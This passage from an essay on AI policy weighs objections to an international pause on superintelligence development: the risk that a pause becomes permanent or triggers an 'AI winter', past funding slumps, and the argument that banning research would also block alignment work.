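Some people would refuse even a pause that every country joined. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) reverses the title of MIRI's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction, and a pause could easily become permanent. Long-term improvement in computer chips and a huge surge of investment drive AI progress, and the investment depends on confidence. If a pause frightened investors away, it would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little research funding, and restarting would be difficult.

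Grace, by contrast, considers the risk of stopping for an extremely long time low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. History gives some support for her view, since AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times. Companies could also keep selling their existing models, as the supporter of a pause points out in Alexander's dialogue, so the industry would still have some income. But neither earlier slump involved a worldwide ban with inspectors, and a government used to controlling AI might be slow to give up that control.

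An older objection is that a pause would waste the time it gained. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment and capability work are almost inseparable. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to study, and the essay describes their work from that period as pretty bad, citing MIRI as an example. MIRI's leaders can hardly dismiss this, since they called their own research from those years a failure.

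A halt today would be different, because researchers could still study the powerful models that exist. The objection is stronger against the draft agreement's ban on research. If the same experiment can make an AI both safer and more capable, officials will struggle to block progress on capabilities without also blocking progress on safety. They would have to decide case by case, and alignment researchers could need permission to do the work that the halt was meant to give them time for.
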